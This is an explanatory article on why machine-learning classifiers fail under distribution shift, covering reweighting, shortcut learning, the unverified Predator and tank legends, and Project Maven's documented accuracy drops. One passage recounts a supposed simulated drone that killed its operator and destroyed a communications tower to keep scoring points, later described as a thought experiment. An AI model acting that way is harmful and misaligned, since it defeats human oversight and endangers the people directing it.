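# Brittleness of machine-learning systems outside their training distribution

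## Why a learned system can fail when conditions change

Brittleness, in machine learning, is a large loss of performance after a change in conditions that a competent person would handle easily. A program that distinguishes tanks from trucks in nearly every desert photograph may do no better than chance once snow covers the ground, although the vehicles are the same and a soldier could still easily tell them apart. The best-known example is a story, possibly untrue, about a Predator drone that learned to recognize its targets in the desert and failed in the Arctic. Much of the explanation for brittleness is that a fitting procedure, rather than a person, selects the rule the program applies, and it does so using one particular collection of examples.

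### Fitting a classifier to examples

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. To build one for vehicles, engineers collect photographs and people label each one "tank" or "truck". The computer stores a photograph as a long list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. The classifier is a function h from these lists to labels, with adjustable numbers called parameters. A neural network may have millions of them. Training starts with arbitrary parameters, runs the photographs through h, and uses a loss function to measure how far the outputs disagree with the human labels. The loss can be counted as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, though in practice training uses a smooth function similar to this. The training procedure then shifts the parameters in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats these steps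 many thousands of times. This is usually called empirical risk minimisation, which *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) defines as choosing the function with the lowest average loss on the training examples.

What the engineers want, of course, is a low loss on photographs that nobody has taken yet. To connect the two they need an assumption about where photographs come from. The training distribution, P, is the probability distribution from which the training examples come: it gives a probability to every possible pair of image x and label y, and it reflects where the cameras stood, in which season, and what was parked there. The deployment distribution, Q, does the same for the images that the system meets in use. Each has its own error:

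error under P = E_P[ loss(h(x), y) ]

error under Q = E_Q[ loss(h(x), y) ]

where E stands for the average over all the pairs that the distribution yields. Training pushes down an estimate of the first quantity. The user lives with the second. Distribution shift is any difference between P and Q.

Engineers test a classifier on labelled photographs that they set aside before training, usually at random. Generalisation means performing well on inputs that were not in the training data, and this held-out test measures one kind of it. But as Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, a random split makes the training and test sets samples from the same distribution. The test photographs are therefore in-distribution, so if all the training photographs show sand, all the test photographs do too.

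The similarity between training and test data is an artefact of how the data are prepared. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, derives from an older collection whose compilers had gathered samples from different writers under different conditions. The makers of MNIST shuffled these samples so that the training and test sets had a similar mix of writers. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, object that shuffling is "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us". Shuffling also discards information, because the differences between writers would have shown which patterns hold steady.

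Inputs from any distribution other than P are out-of-distribution. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) remark in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that the term has no generally agreed definition. Writers use it both for a familiar kind of image that has become more frequent and for a kind that never occurred in training. The broad definition used here covers both, though the mathematics below is very different for each.

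### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

The probability of an image x with label y, p(x, y), equals both p(x) p(y|x), the probability of the image times the probability of the label given the image, and p(y) p(x|y), the probability of the label times the probability of the image given the label. In the standard types of distribution shift, one factor in one of these products changes while the other factor in that product stays fixed.

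In covariate shift, the images change but the correct way to label them stays the same. The distribution of images in use, q(x), differs from the training distribution, p(x), while q(y|x) = p(y|x). This happens when engineers train a system on summer photographs of tanks and trucks and the army uses it in winter. Snow changes the images, but the correct label for a tank is still "tank". Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone whose vision model learned from daytime images and which has to fly at night.

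Label shift changes how common each class is but not what examples of each class look like, so q(y) differs from p(y) while q(x|y) = p(x|y). Suppose half the training photographs show tanks and half show trucks, and the classifier recognises 95% of tanks but mistakes 5% of trucks for tanks. On a road where one vehicle in a hundred is a tank, both rates stay the same, and so does the overall accuracy of 95%. But out of 10,000 vehicles, the classifier labels 95 tanks and 495 trucks as tanks, so only about 16% of its tank detections are correct. Label shift is comparatively easy to correct because the correction needs only one weight, q(y)/p(y), per class. *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (2019) contrasts this with the difficulty of estimating a ratio over high-dimensional images.

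In concept shift, the correct label for the same image changes, so q(y|x) differs from p(y|x). Suppose the classes are "hostile" and "not hostile" instead of "tank" and "truck". A pickup with a mounted gun belongs to the enemy in one war and to an ally in the next, and the photographs may be indistinguishable. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) associates concept shift with classes that people define relative to some frame of reference, as they do with hostility. Recognising the vehicle more accurately does not help, so someone has to supply new labels.

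### Reweighting, and why it cannot reach the snow

If covariate shift only makes some familiar images rarer and others more frequent, there is an exact remedy on paper, which Shimodaira proposed in 2000. Weight each training example by q(x)/p(x), the factor by which that sort of image is more common in deployment than in training. Then

E_P[ (q(x)/p(x)) · loss ] = Σ p(x) p(y|x) · (q(x)/p(x)) · loss = Σ q(x) p(y|x) · loss = E_Q[ loss ].

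The sums run over all images and labels (integrals, if x is continuous). The middle step cancels p(x), and the last step uses the fact that p(y|x) = q(y|x) under covariate shift. The error under Q therefore equals a weighted error under P, which the engineers can estimate from the old labelled photographs if they know the weights.

Suppose that 90% of the training images show sand and 10% show gravel, and that the classifier errs on 2% of the sand images and 20% of the gravel images. Its error under the training distribution P is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 3.8%. In deployment, 20% of the images show sand and 80% show gravel, so the weights are 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22 for sand and 0.8/0.1 = 8 for gravel. The weighted error is 0.004 + 0.16 = 16.4%, which equals the classifier's error on the deployment images.

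The weight of 8 creates a practical problem because a few gravel photographs now decide most of the result. If those few are unusual, they can distort the estimate. According to *Stratified Learning* (2021), weighting can reduce bias while greatly increasing variance, and Kimura and Hino describe the plain version of the method as unstable in numerical experiments. The weights are also guesses. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) points out that much of the existing work assumes either that the ratio has an upper bound or that it is known exactly.

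The method fails completely where p(x) is zero. Suppose the deployment mix is 10% sand, 40% gravel and 50% snow, and the training set contains no snow. The weight q(x)/p(x) for a snow image would require dividing by zero, but no error message appears because the method computes weights only for training images. The weighted sum therefore covers only sand and gravel, and gives 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 8.2%. The true error is 8.2% plus half the error on snow, so it could be anywhere from 8.2% to 58.2%. If the training set is all desert and the deployment is all snow, every training image has weight zero, and the estimated error is zero for every classifier.

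Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that reweighting is exact if the training distribution's support (the set of inputs where its density is above zero) covers the deployment distribution's support. If some deployment inputs lie outside the training support, and the loss is always above zero, as the common cross-entropy loss is, the weighted training error is strictly lower than the true deployment error for every classifier, which makes the classifier look better than it is. Their remedy is to collect a small number of labelled deployment examples to represent the uncovered part, so information about snow still has to come from snow or some other source besides the desert photographs.

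Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, add that the distinction between covariate and concept shift blurs outside the training support. The training distribution leaves p(y|x) arbitrary wherever p(x) is zero, so if it contains no snow images, the data can't show whether the labelling rule for them has changed. People are confident that a tank in snow is a tank because they already know about tanks. The classifier may well still succeed on snow images if its rule depends on features that snow doesn't alter.

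### A worked example: background against shape

Suppose a system learns to tell tanks from trucks using 1,000 training photographs, half of each. Tanks mostly stand on sand and trucks mostly on roads, so the rule "sand means tank, anything else means truck" is right 95% of the time. The rule "turret means tank" is right only 85% of the time, because dust, netting and bad angles hide some turrets and make some trucks appear to have one. If the system can use only one feature, a procedure that minimises training error will select the background rule, which makes 50 mistakes, over the turret rule, which makes 150. The background rule is also about 95% accurate on a held-out test, which confirms the choice.

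When it snows, no sand is visible, so the background rule classifies every vehicle as a truck. Only half of them are trucks, so its accuracy falls from 95% to 50%, and it misses every tank. The shape rule would still be 85% accurate, as long as snow hides turrets no more often than dust did.

Letting the learner use both features instead of one changes nothing in this example. The odds that the background cue is right are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, and the odds for the shape cue are 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1. If the two cues err independently, then whenever they conflict in the desert, the background is more likely to be right, by roughly 3.4 to 1. A learner that combines both cues perfectly therefore gives the same answers as the background rule and collapses in the same way.

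Reweighting could in principle correct this failure. The training set contains about 25 tanks that are not on sand, and a tank in snow belongs with them if pictures are described only by the two cues. Weights on image-label pairs would count each of these photographs 20 times, which raises the background rule's weighted error to 50% and leaves the shape rule's at 15%. But the correction then depends entirely on about 25 photographs. A neural network also works with pixels rather than the two cues, and the pixels of snow look nothing like those of a road, so the support problem returns.

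A learned system can fail when conditions change because it relies on a shortcut feature, a property of the input that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in other conditions. The term comes from Geirhos and colleagues, who illustrate it with a network they trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned location rather than shape. Both features fit the training images equally well, so the network had no way to learn from them which one the researchers intended.

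Arjovsky and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the tank arithmetic. They sorted handwritten digits into two classes, 0–4 and 5–9, and flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that the digit's shape could predict at most 75% of them. They then coloured each image red or green so that colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one part of the training data and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test data. Ordinary training gave 87.4% accuracy on the training data and 17.1% on the test data, well below chance, because colour now usually indicated the wrong class. The same kind of network trained on grey images scored 73.0% on the test data.

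The coloured-digit test is a constructed case, with a shortcut stronger than most natural ones. It also shows that the type of shift depends partly on how the data arise. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) describes several versions of the test. In some, the relation between image and label changes from one environment to the next. In another, a selection step links colour to label but leaves the relation between image and label intact, so the shift is purely a covariate shift. A user who sees only the drop in accuracy could not tell which kind of shift had occurred.

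In the tank example, the network learned the shortcut because it predicted the label better in training. Real networks may learn a shortcut even when it predicts less well. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports experiments on synthetic data with two features, which varied how well each feature predicts the label and how easily a network can extract it from the input. In these experiments, networks could rely too heavily on the easier feature even when the other predicted better. So if background is easier to extract than shape, a network might rely too heavily on it even when the background cue is right 85% of the time and the shape cue 95%.

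It is less clear how shortcuts develop during training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that, in a small two-layer network, the shortcut competes with the true signal and eventually suppresses it when the false correlation is at its strongest. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) reach a more hopeful result for the same family of training methods. In their coloured-digit experiments, the network fitted colour first, but digit shape later came to dominate, and their theory predicts that training on small random batches favours the genuine feature. The results do not directly contradict each other because their assumptions differ (Li and colleagues assume separate subnetworks for the two features), but neither is enough to predict how a large vision system would behave.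 Li and colleagues also note that the field has no single formal definition of a shortcut. Some researchers define it by failure under distribution shift, as here, others by the absence of a causal link to the label, and others by sensitivity to tiny deliberate changes in the input.

### Overfitting, distribution shift and input that does not fit

Distribution shift is different from overfitting, though people often confuse the two. An overfitted classifier has learned accidental details of its particular training photographs, such as a scratch on one lens, and it fails on new photographs from the same desert. A held-out test reveals this if, for example, the classifier scores 99% on the training set and 70% on the held-out set. The background rule in the tank example is not overfitted in this sense, because it scores 95% on both, and more desert photographs of the same kind would only support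 the rule. Geirhos and colleagues likewise distinguish overfitting features, which fail the in-distribution test, from shortcut features, which pass it.

Sinha and colleagues point out that a model may do badly on rare inputs even when the training and deployment distributions, P and Q, are identical, because its finite training set contained few of them. For example, one tank in ten thousand may be upside down in both training and deployment.

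An input can also have a form that the system cannot process. Kimura and Hino define the classifier as a function on lists of d numbers, with d fixed. A network whose first layer takes three colour values for each of 224 × 224 pixels needs 150,528 numbers, but a thermal camera of the same resolution, with one value per pixel, supplies only 50,176. The network then produces no output, so its error under Q is undefined. Engineers usually make the input fit by copying the thermal channel three times or rescaling the image. The network can then run, but this is distribution shift, because it now receives images of a kind that P never produced.

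## The Predator drone story and what can be verified

In the story, the US military trained a Predator drone's target recognition on images of the desert. It worked well there, but in the Arctic it could no longer recognise its targets. The lesson is the same as in the tank-and-truck example. The story is believable, but it has no known source and should count as unverified.

### Looking for the original

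Web searches have turned up no original source for the story, and no report, interview or news article that gives the year, the unit, the place in the Arctic or the number of targets the system missed. An original may still exist, perhaps in an unrecorded talk or an unreleased military document. Without it, we can't tell who first told the story or what evidence they had.

The Predator story does not appear in the transcript of one plausible source, *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), a podcast interview with Toner, who was then director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Toner does say that machine-learning systems "really are pretty brittle" and easy to spoof, and that they are poorly suited to battlefields, where conditions are unpredictable and an adversary is trying to mislead them. This was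 a general opinion about the systems of 2019 and is not evidence for the Predator story.

In the forum thread *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, one commenter repeats a claim, which he attributes to Pakistan, that Predator drones routinely bomb outdoor weddings after mistaking them for al-Qaeda rallies. He admits that he could not immediately find an authoritative source. A Predator had a human crew who watched its video and chose its targets, so even a confirmed case would more likely be a human error than a classifier error.

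The most similar story that has a source comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. For *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager Needs to Be Prepared to Answer*, CSIS researchers spoke to a former defence official who had supported Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for detecting objects in drone video. The official said that Maven had a labelled dataset suited to deserts with clear skies and high sun, but "if you take that AI model to a snowy landscape, the performance drops".

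This claim is second-hand and anonymous. The official named no aircraft, trial or figure, and could have been reporting a measurement or stating what any engineer would expect. The claim is also milder than the Predator story. A fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% would count as a drop in performance, but a drone that can't recognise its targets would have to fall much further, to something like 10%.

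### Dates, aircraft and Arctic trials

The US Air Force retired the MQ-1 Predator in March 2018. Maven, the obvious candidate for the software, began in about April 2017, when deputy defence secretary Bob Work signed the memo launching it. If the story is about Maven's software on an Air Force Predator, the training, the success in the desert and the trip north all have to fit into about eleven months. This is possible but tight, and according to CSIS, Maven spent those early years supporting operations in Africa and the Middle East.

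The dates do not rule the story out, because "Predator" and "target recognition" are both loose terms. People often call any large armed drone a Predator, including the MQ-9 Reaper, which began as the Predator B and stayed in service. Researchers were also training neural networks to classify tanks in radar images long before Maven began in 2017, and someone could have tried an older method on a Predator. But reading either term this loosely makes the story vaguer and harder to check.

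No public record has surfaced of an Arctic trial of target recognition on a Predator. C4ISRNET (2020) reported that American and Canadian forces at the Arctic Edge 20 exercise in Alaska worked on adapting other military equipment, designed for hot, dry places, to cold, wet ones. They tested a water purification system and a bomb-disposal robot. A person steers the robot by remote control, so any difficulties it had in the cold were unrelated to training data.

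Drones also have trouble in the Arctic for reasons unrelated to what a classifier has learned. DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, describes Norwegian soldiers who hide from drones in quinzhees, shelters they hollow out of heaped snow. It attributes their success to the physics of snow, which thermal cameras have difficulty compensating for. It also reports that the Skydio X10D, a small American drone, struggled in the Arctic conditions its buyers wanted it for.

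A human analyst would also miss a soldier inside the quinzhee. If the snow blocks the soldier's body heat, the thermal image contains little or nothing to recognise, and training on more images of snow would not help. A failure that a competent person would share is a limit of the sensor rather than brittleness. Someone watching a failed Arctic trial could easily confuse the two, and might later describe either as "the AI didn't work in the snow".

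### What an account would have to include

An account of the Predator trial can't count as evidence of brittleness unless it identifies the sensor. Predators carried both daylight and infrared cameras, and moving from desert to snow affects their images differently. In a daylight image, snow changes the colour and brightness of everything around the vehicle. In an infrared image, the vehicle's visibility depends on the difference in temperature between it and the ground. A tank with its engine running may stand out better against frozen ground than against hot sand, but one that has stood cold all night may almost disappear.

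The account would also have to identify the targets and specify whether they were the same in both places. If the desert trial used tan tanks and the Arctic trial used tanks with white paint or a covering of snow, both the background and the target changed, and the result can't show which change caused the failure. The software version matters for the same reason, since engineers often retrain or adjust a system between trials.

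"Failed" could mean that the system missed real targets or that it reported targets where there were none, and these errors call for different remedies. The number of targets also matters. Suppose the system found 95% of vehicles in the desert and 12 out of 20 in the Arctic. With so few vehicles, the 95% confidence interval for the Arctic detection rate runs from about 36% to 81%. The trial would be good evidence of a real decline, but it wouldn't show whether the decline was moderate or disastrous. This interval also assumes twenty separate vehicles, whereas twenty video frames of one tank are closer to a single observation.

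Finally, someone would have to show the same Arctic images to trained analysts. If the analysts found 19 of the 20 vehicles and the software found 12, the information was in the images and the software failed to use it. If the analysts also found 12, the cause was probably the camera, the weather or good camouflage. The Predator story includes none of these details.

### The neural network and the tanks

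In a similar, older story, the US Army trains a neural network to find tanks in photographs, but the network learns to recognize the weather instead. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern collected versions going back to 1992 and two related anecdotes from the 1960s, and concluded that the incident probably never happened.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's version from 2008 is one of the most detailed. The researchers have 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of forest without tanks. They train the network on half of each set, and it classifies the remaining 100 photographs perfectly. The Pentagon then tries it on its own photographs, and it does no better than chance. The tank pictures all came from cloudy days and the empty forest pictures from sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise clouds. The story clearly illustrates how a shortcut feature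 can pass a held-out test, which may be part of why people keep telling it.

The versions contradict each other on almost every point. In Yudkowsky's version the tanks were photographed under cloud, while in Alexander Harrowell's, written in 2017, they were photographed in sunshine because the Red Army usually trained in good weather. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, blamed a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. In Blay Whitby's version the network relied on the angle of the shadows, because the photographer had photographed the tanks in the morning and the empty range after lunch. The task also varies. In some versions the network has to tell American tanks from Russian ones, and in one it has to tell real tanks from plywood copies.

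Faulty memory could explain some of this variation even if the story were based on a real event, so the contradictions alone don't prove it false. Gwern's stronger evidence is that he and several others searched for more than half a decade and found only secondary sources citing each other. He thinks the story probably began in the 1960s, when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked a speculative question at a conference about some early neural-network research. The work then became classified, and nobody followed up on the question. According to Gwern, the researchers had constructed their training set in a way that avoided the problem.

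Two of the versions Gwern collected closely resemble the Predator story. In Gordon Rugg's, from 2007, NATO researchers hope to use their network in missiles, but they have photographed NATO tanks in sunny Arizona and Warsaw Pact tanks on the steppes in winter. Rugg says the story is probably an urban legend. The other, a 2015 Reddit comment, describes US Army tests of image-recognising missile seekers in the 1980s. According to the comment, the seekers did very well on NATO tanks in northern Germany and very badly elsewhere, because they had been responding to tank-like details in the trees. They reacted to other vehicles in the same forests and missed tanks that stood alone on desert ranges.

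The Reddit comment is the Predator story with the terrain reversed, and it is just as poorly sourced. It shows that a story about a weapon's vision system failing on new terrain was circulating two years before Maven began. The Predator story could derive from it or from Rugg's version, but there is no documented link.

### How illustrations become incidents

If Gwern is right about Fredkin, the tank story began as a question about what might go wrong and was later retold as something that had happened. The same thing has happened more recently with a classifier that distinguishes wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. Right after the former official's remark about snow, CSIS presents this as an error by researchers at the University of Washington. But as Gwern points out, the researchers wrote that they had trained the bad classifier intentionally, to test whether people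 would notice the fault when shown an explanation of its decisions. Gwern had caught another writer making the same mistake in 2017.

A third example dates from May 2023, when Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. He said that the drone killed its operator for calling off a strike and that, after being trained not to do that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to reach it. News outlets around the world picked up the account. The Air Force denied that it had run any such simulation, and Hamilton said that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He maintained that the outcome was plausible and that nobody needed to run the experiment to see it.

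In Hamilton's example, the drone misbehaves because its points reward the wrong thing. Conditions don't change, so the problem isn't brittleness. Like the Predator story, it was a hypothetical that came to be retold as a real event. But Hamilton's account had a named speaker and a date, so reporters knew whom to ask, and the correction came within days of the coverage. The Predator story has no known author who could withdraw it.

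Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, a research centre that works for the US Defense Department, uses an imagined desert-to-snow failure as an illustration in its post "Out of Distribution Detection: Knowing When AI Doesn't Know". A hypothetical example can explain a mechanism well, but a reader who forgets that this one was imaginary is left with something very like the Predator story. It is not known whether the story arose this way, from this post or any other.

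### A real mechanism without a real incident

The Predator story can describe a real mechanism accurately even if every event in it is invented. The claim that a recogniser trained in the desert can fail in snow follows from how training works, and the coloured-digit experiment supports it. Controlled tests of aerial detectors in new terrain provide more direct evidence.

For the same reason, hearing the story should barely change anyone's opinion about whether the event took place. By Bayes' rule,

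odds after hearing it = odds before × P(people tell it | it happened) / P(people tell it | it did not happen).

The story is vivid and technically plausible, so people might well tell it whether or not it happened, as they seem to have done with the tanks. Suppose it is 1.5 times as likely to circulate if it is true as if it is false. Someone who gave it a 20% chance before hearing it (odds of 1 to 4) should then raise that to about 27% (odds of 1.5 to 4). A trial report with a date, a sensor and error rates would be much less likely to exist if the story were false, so it could reasonably move the same person most of the way to certainty.

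Whether the story is true matters even when a teacher warns that it may not be, because such warnings tend to get lost. Yudkowsky and Whitby both gave this warning when they told the tank story, but a computing textbook by Linda Null and Julie Lobur describes the tank project as one that the US military really conducted.

Citing the Predator story as fact also overstates how much is known. A programme manager who hears it is told that the failure was total and that the Arctic caused it, but neither is established. If the problem was actually a thermal camera, the manager may pay for thousands of labelled snow images that won't help. The manager may also reject a system that a few weeks of extra training would have made usable, if performance dropped only modestly.

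Gwern objects that the tank story exaggerates a real but less important problem. He would prefer that people use real examples of dataset bias and worry more about AI systems that pursue the wrong objective. The advice to use real examples applies equally to the Predator story. His advice to worry more about wrong objectives is more debatable, because disproving a famous example doesn't show how common or harmful real cases of dataset bias are.

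## Project Maven from the Middle East to the Philippines and Ukraine

Project Maven is a US Defense Department programme that uses machine learning to find people, vehicles and buildings in drone video and satellite images. It is the documented case closest to the Predator story, because its early detectors learned from Middle Eastern video and later did badly in jungle and snow. Most public information about these failures comes from a few officers and one journalist, who define almost none of the percentages they give.

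The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 because drones were recording far more video than people could watch. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book about the programme, says in The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026) that the military sometimes analysed as little as 4% of the footage.

### How the detectors work

Maven's software had to find an unknown number of objects in a picture that was mostly empty ground, whereas the classifier in the tank-and-truck example only names the one vehicle in a photograph. The software processed the video frame by frame, drew a box around each object it detected and labeled it, for example as "person" or "vehicle". An analyst watching the feed then checked the boxes and corrected the wrong ones.

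People labelled more than 150,000 images by hand to train the first versions, and the team hoped to have a million by the end of January 2018. Allen (2017) explained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the detectors needed this many images to handle different altitudes, viewing angles, image resolutions and object densities.

The labels were also unreliable at first. Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that the project began with volunteer labellers from the armed services, who were inconsistent and sometimes scrawled expletives on the images when they got fed up. Commercial labelling firms then took over, with mixed results.

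A detector's "accuracy" can mean its recall, the share of real objects it finds, or its precision, the share of its boxes that are right. Suppose a video shows 100 vehicles, and the detector boxes 80 of them but also draws 120 boxes around rocks and bushes. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 80/200, or 40%. An officer could honestly call this detector 80% accurate even though an analyst would find that most of its detections were wrong.

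Both numbers also depend on how confident the algorithm must be before it shows a detection. Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, Maven's deputy chief, told a conference in May 2018 that operators could set this threshold themselves. Some might want only detections at 80% confidence or higher, he said, while others might go down to 20% to catch things a person would miss, C4ISRNET reported. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision, so percentages from two places are comparable only if the threshold was the same. The threshold's usefulness also depends on the detector's calibration, meaning how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. At least one Air Force target detector reported high confidence when it was wrong.

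### The first deployment

Maven's algorithms went into operational use in December 2017, on video from a small drone called the ScanEagle. The most detailed contemporary account is Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017), which relies largely on Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project. A few days into the trial, the software identified people, cars and types of building correctly about 60% of the time. The team refined the algorithm six times in about eight days, and by then the figure was about 80%.

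Shanahan said the algorithm still worked in the new place, but the surroundings differed from the archive video it was trained on. He said there might be more scrub brush, fewer buildings, or animals that had not appeared in certain videos. He seems to have meant these as examples, so they may not be a full or exact list of what changed.

The article places the trial at an undisclosed location in the Middle East, where the archive video also came from. Later accounts point to Africa. Floyd said that the first algorithm went to Africa Command, where staff retrained it six times in five days. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's Big AI Program, Maven, Already Hunts Data in Middle East, Africa* dates its use there to December 2017. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, names the country as Somalia. The first move was therefore probably from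 the Middle East to Somalia, which would explain why the archive video was a poor match.

Shanahan's account does not give the algorithm's accuracy on held-out Middle Eastern video, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 60% to 80% was recovery from distribution shift. If the algorithm had scored 85% on that video, it lost 25 points in the move and regained 20. If it had scored 62%, the move did almost no harm and the updates improved a detector that was already weak. The account also does not define "correctly" or say which video the team used to measure it. If the test scenes came from the same few sites as the retraining images, 80% may overstate how well the detector would have done at other sites.

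According to Kraus, the operators who received the software found it useless and disconnected it. Manson explained to Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that the detection boxes flickered on and off because the algorithm assessed each frame separately and might find an object in one and lose it in the next. The team then sent someone who understood the analysts' work to help, and the operators began to find the detections sometimes useful. During one live raid, the algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the analysts had seen.

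Even so, Kraus writes, more than half of the detections were wrong. This and Shanahan's 80% could both be true, as with the imaginary detector that has 80% recall and 40% precision. The two figures may also describe different weeks or different versions of the software.

The algorithms made some errors that no analyst would make. *The AI that transformed American warfare* (2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that they labelled clouds over Somalia as flying school buses and, in Afghanistan the next year, labelled trees as people and rocks as buildings. Floyd compared the algorithm to a young airman who needs some time on the first day to understand the mission and the area. But a new airman can already recognize clouds, trees and rocks, and has to learn local details such as which roads are busy and who lives where.

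### From Afghanistan to the Philippines

The best-known figures for a change of terrain come from Manson's book. As *The AI that transformed American warfare* relays them, the models' success rate was 70% in Afghanistan but only 30% in the Philippines, where people appeared against dense jungle instead of dry, yellowish earth. Manson similarly told The Wire China that the capabilities "completely collapsed to 30 percent accuracy or lower", and added that the objects were different too.

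These accounts describe the 30% as a "success rate" or "accuracy", which could mean recall, precision or something else. They also don't give the date, the camera, the number of objects or the confidence threshold. A fall from 70% to 30% is large enough that something clearly went wrong, but we can't determine the cause from these figures.

They can't separate even the two causes that Manson mentions. To do that, someone would have to test the same detector on four combinations:

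| | Dusty ground | Green jungle |
|---|---|---|
| Objects like those in training | about 70% | unknown |
| Unfamiliar objects | unknown | about 30% |

If the background caused the low score, familiar objects in jungle would also score about 30%, and unfamiliar objects on dusty ground would still score about 70%. If the objects caused it, familiar objects in jungle would score about 70%, and unfamiliar objects on dusty ground about 30%. Both explanations fit the published figures, as does a mixture of the two, but they call for different remedies. Fixing a background problem requires many images of jungle, while fixing an object problem requires images of local vehicles, boats and buildings, perhaps including some taken elsewhere.

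Other things probably changed too. People in the two countries dress differently, and the drones may have flown at different heights or carried different cameras. Trees also hide people from human analysts, so blocked views may account for part of the decline. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team had no human baseline and struggled to tell whether algorithms were better or worse than people.

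### Snow and broken tanks in Ukraine

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven from a base in Germany to look for Russian forces. By then the detectors fed the Maven Smart System, the software company Palantir's digital map that combines many sources of intelligence. According to Manson, the algorithms could not recognise tanks or other objects in the snow, and their detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%.

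Besides the changes in season and terrain, the enemy now had large armoured formations instead of a few fighters in pickups, and much of the imagery came from satellites. Kraus writes that Maven had begun training models on satellite photographs only in 2020. A tank that fills hundreds of pixels in drone video may fill a few dozen in a satellite image, and the satellite photographs it from almost directly above. Any or all of these changes could cause a drop in the score.

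The Americans also couldn't use the algorithms to assess the damage from a strike, because the algorithms couldn't tell tanks with their turrets blown off from intact ones. A missing turret removes one of the features that best distinguish a tank from other vehicles. But the task had also changed from finding tanks to identifying destroyed ones. A detector whose only training label is "tank" cannot make that distinction, however clear the picture is. It needs a new class and labelled examples of wrecks, not more pictures of intact tanks in snow.

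In February 2024, Bloomberg published a comparison of Maven with human performance. *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024) relays its findings that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time using various types of imagery, while Maven was closer to 60%, falling to 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of the same report by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the 84% and 60% as results "in tests" for objects in general rather than tanks. Neither version describes the images or explains how the tests treated false alarms.

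The soldiers' 84% is an overall score, with no separate figure for snow. If they also dropped to, say, 40% in snow, the software would have trailed them by only 10 points there, compared with 24 points overall. The figures show that snow was hard for Maven, but not how much harder it was for Maven than for a person, and a claim of brittleness requires that comparison. Soldiers probably coped better, since people rarely need retraining to recognise a tank in winter, but this is a guess.

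These reports may also overlap, so they may not be three independent confirmations. Manson works for Bloomberg, and the 30% in its 2024 report may describe the same early failures as the 10% to 30% she gave in 2026. The unnamed official who told CSIS that Maven's performance dropped in snowy landscapes may have been referring to those failures too.

Maven had also scored about 60% in its first days in Somalia, but that figure covered people, cars and buildings in video from a small drone. The later 60% for tanks therefore does not mean that Maven had made no progress.

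### Retraining in the field

Maven's main way of adapting to a new environment was to collect images there and retrain the algorithm. As Floyd described the procedure in 2018, an analyst who saw the algorithm mistake a palm tree for a person pressed a button marked "train AI", which saved the frames just before and after the mistake. The team sent those frames out of the theatre to people who corrected the labels, the developer retrained the algorithm, and the new version went back to the field. Floyd said the whole process could take a day or less.

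Retraining supplies what reweighting can't, namely labelled examples from the new place.

In Ukraine, the Americans collected new satellite images, including some of the long line of Russian tanks on the way to Kyiv. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that companies including Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division retrained their algorithms overnight. She told The Wire China that the scores started to come back up, "but that took time". Both can be true if one round of training took a night and a reliable detector needed many rounds. By May 2022, according to Kraus, the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to the Ukrainians, with a record of 267 in one day. This suggests that the system had become useful, but the count doesn't measure the detectors' accuracy, because people also used other intelligence to choose and check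 those targets.

A detector retrained on images of a column of tanks could also learn shortcut features. If most of the new examples show tanks in a row on a road, it may rely on the row and the road and miss a single tank at the edge of a wood. No published account reports whether this happened. Finding out would require testing the retrained detector on images of tanks from other places and weeks.

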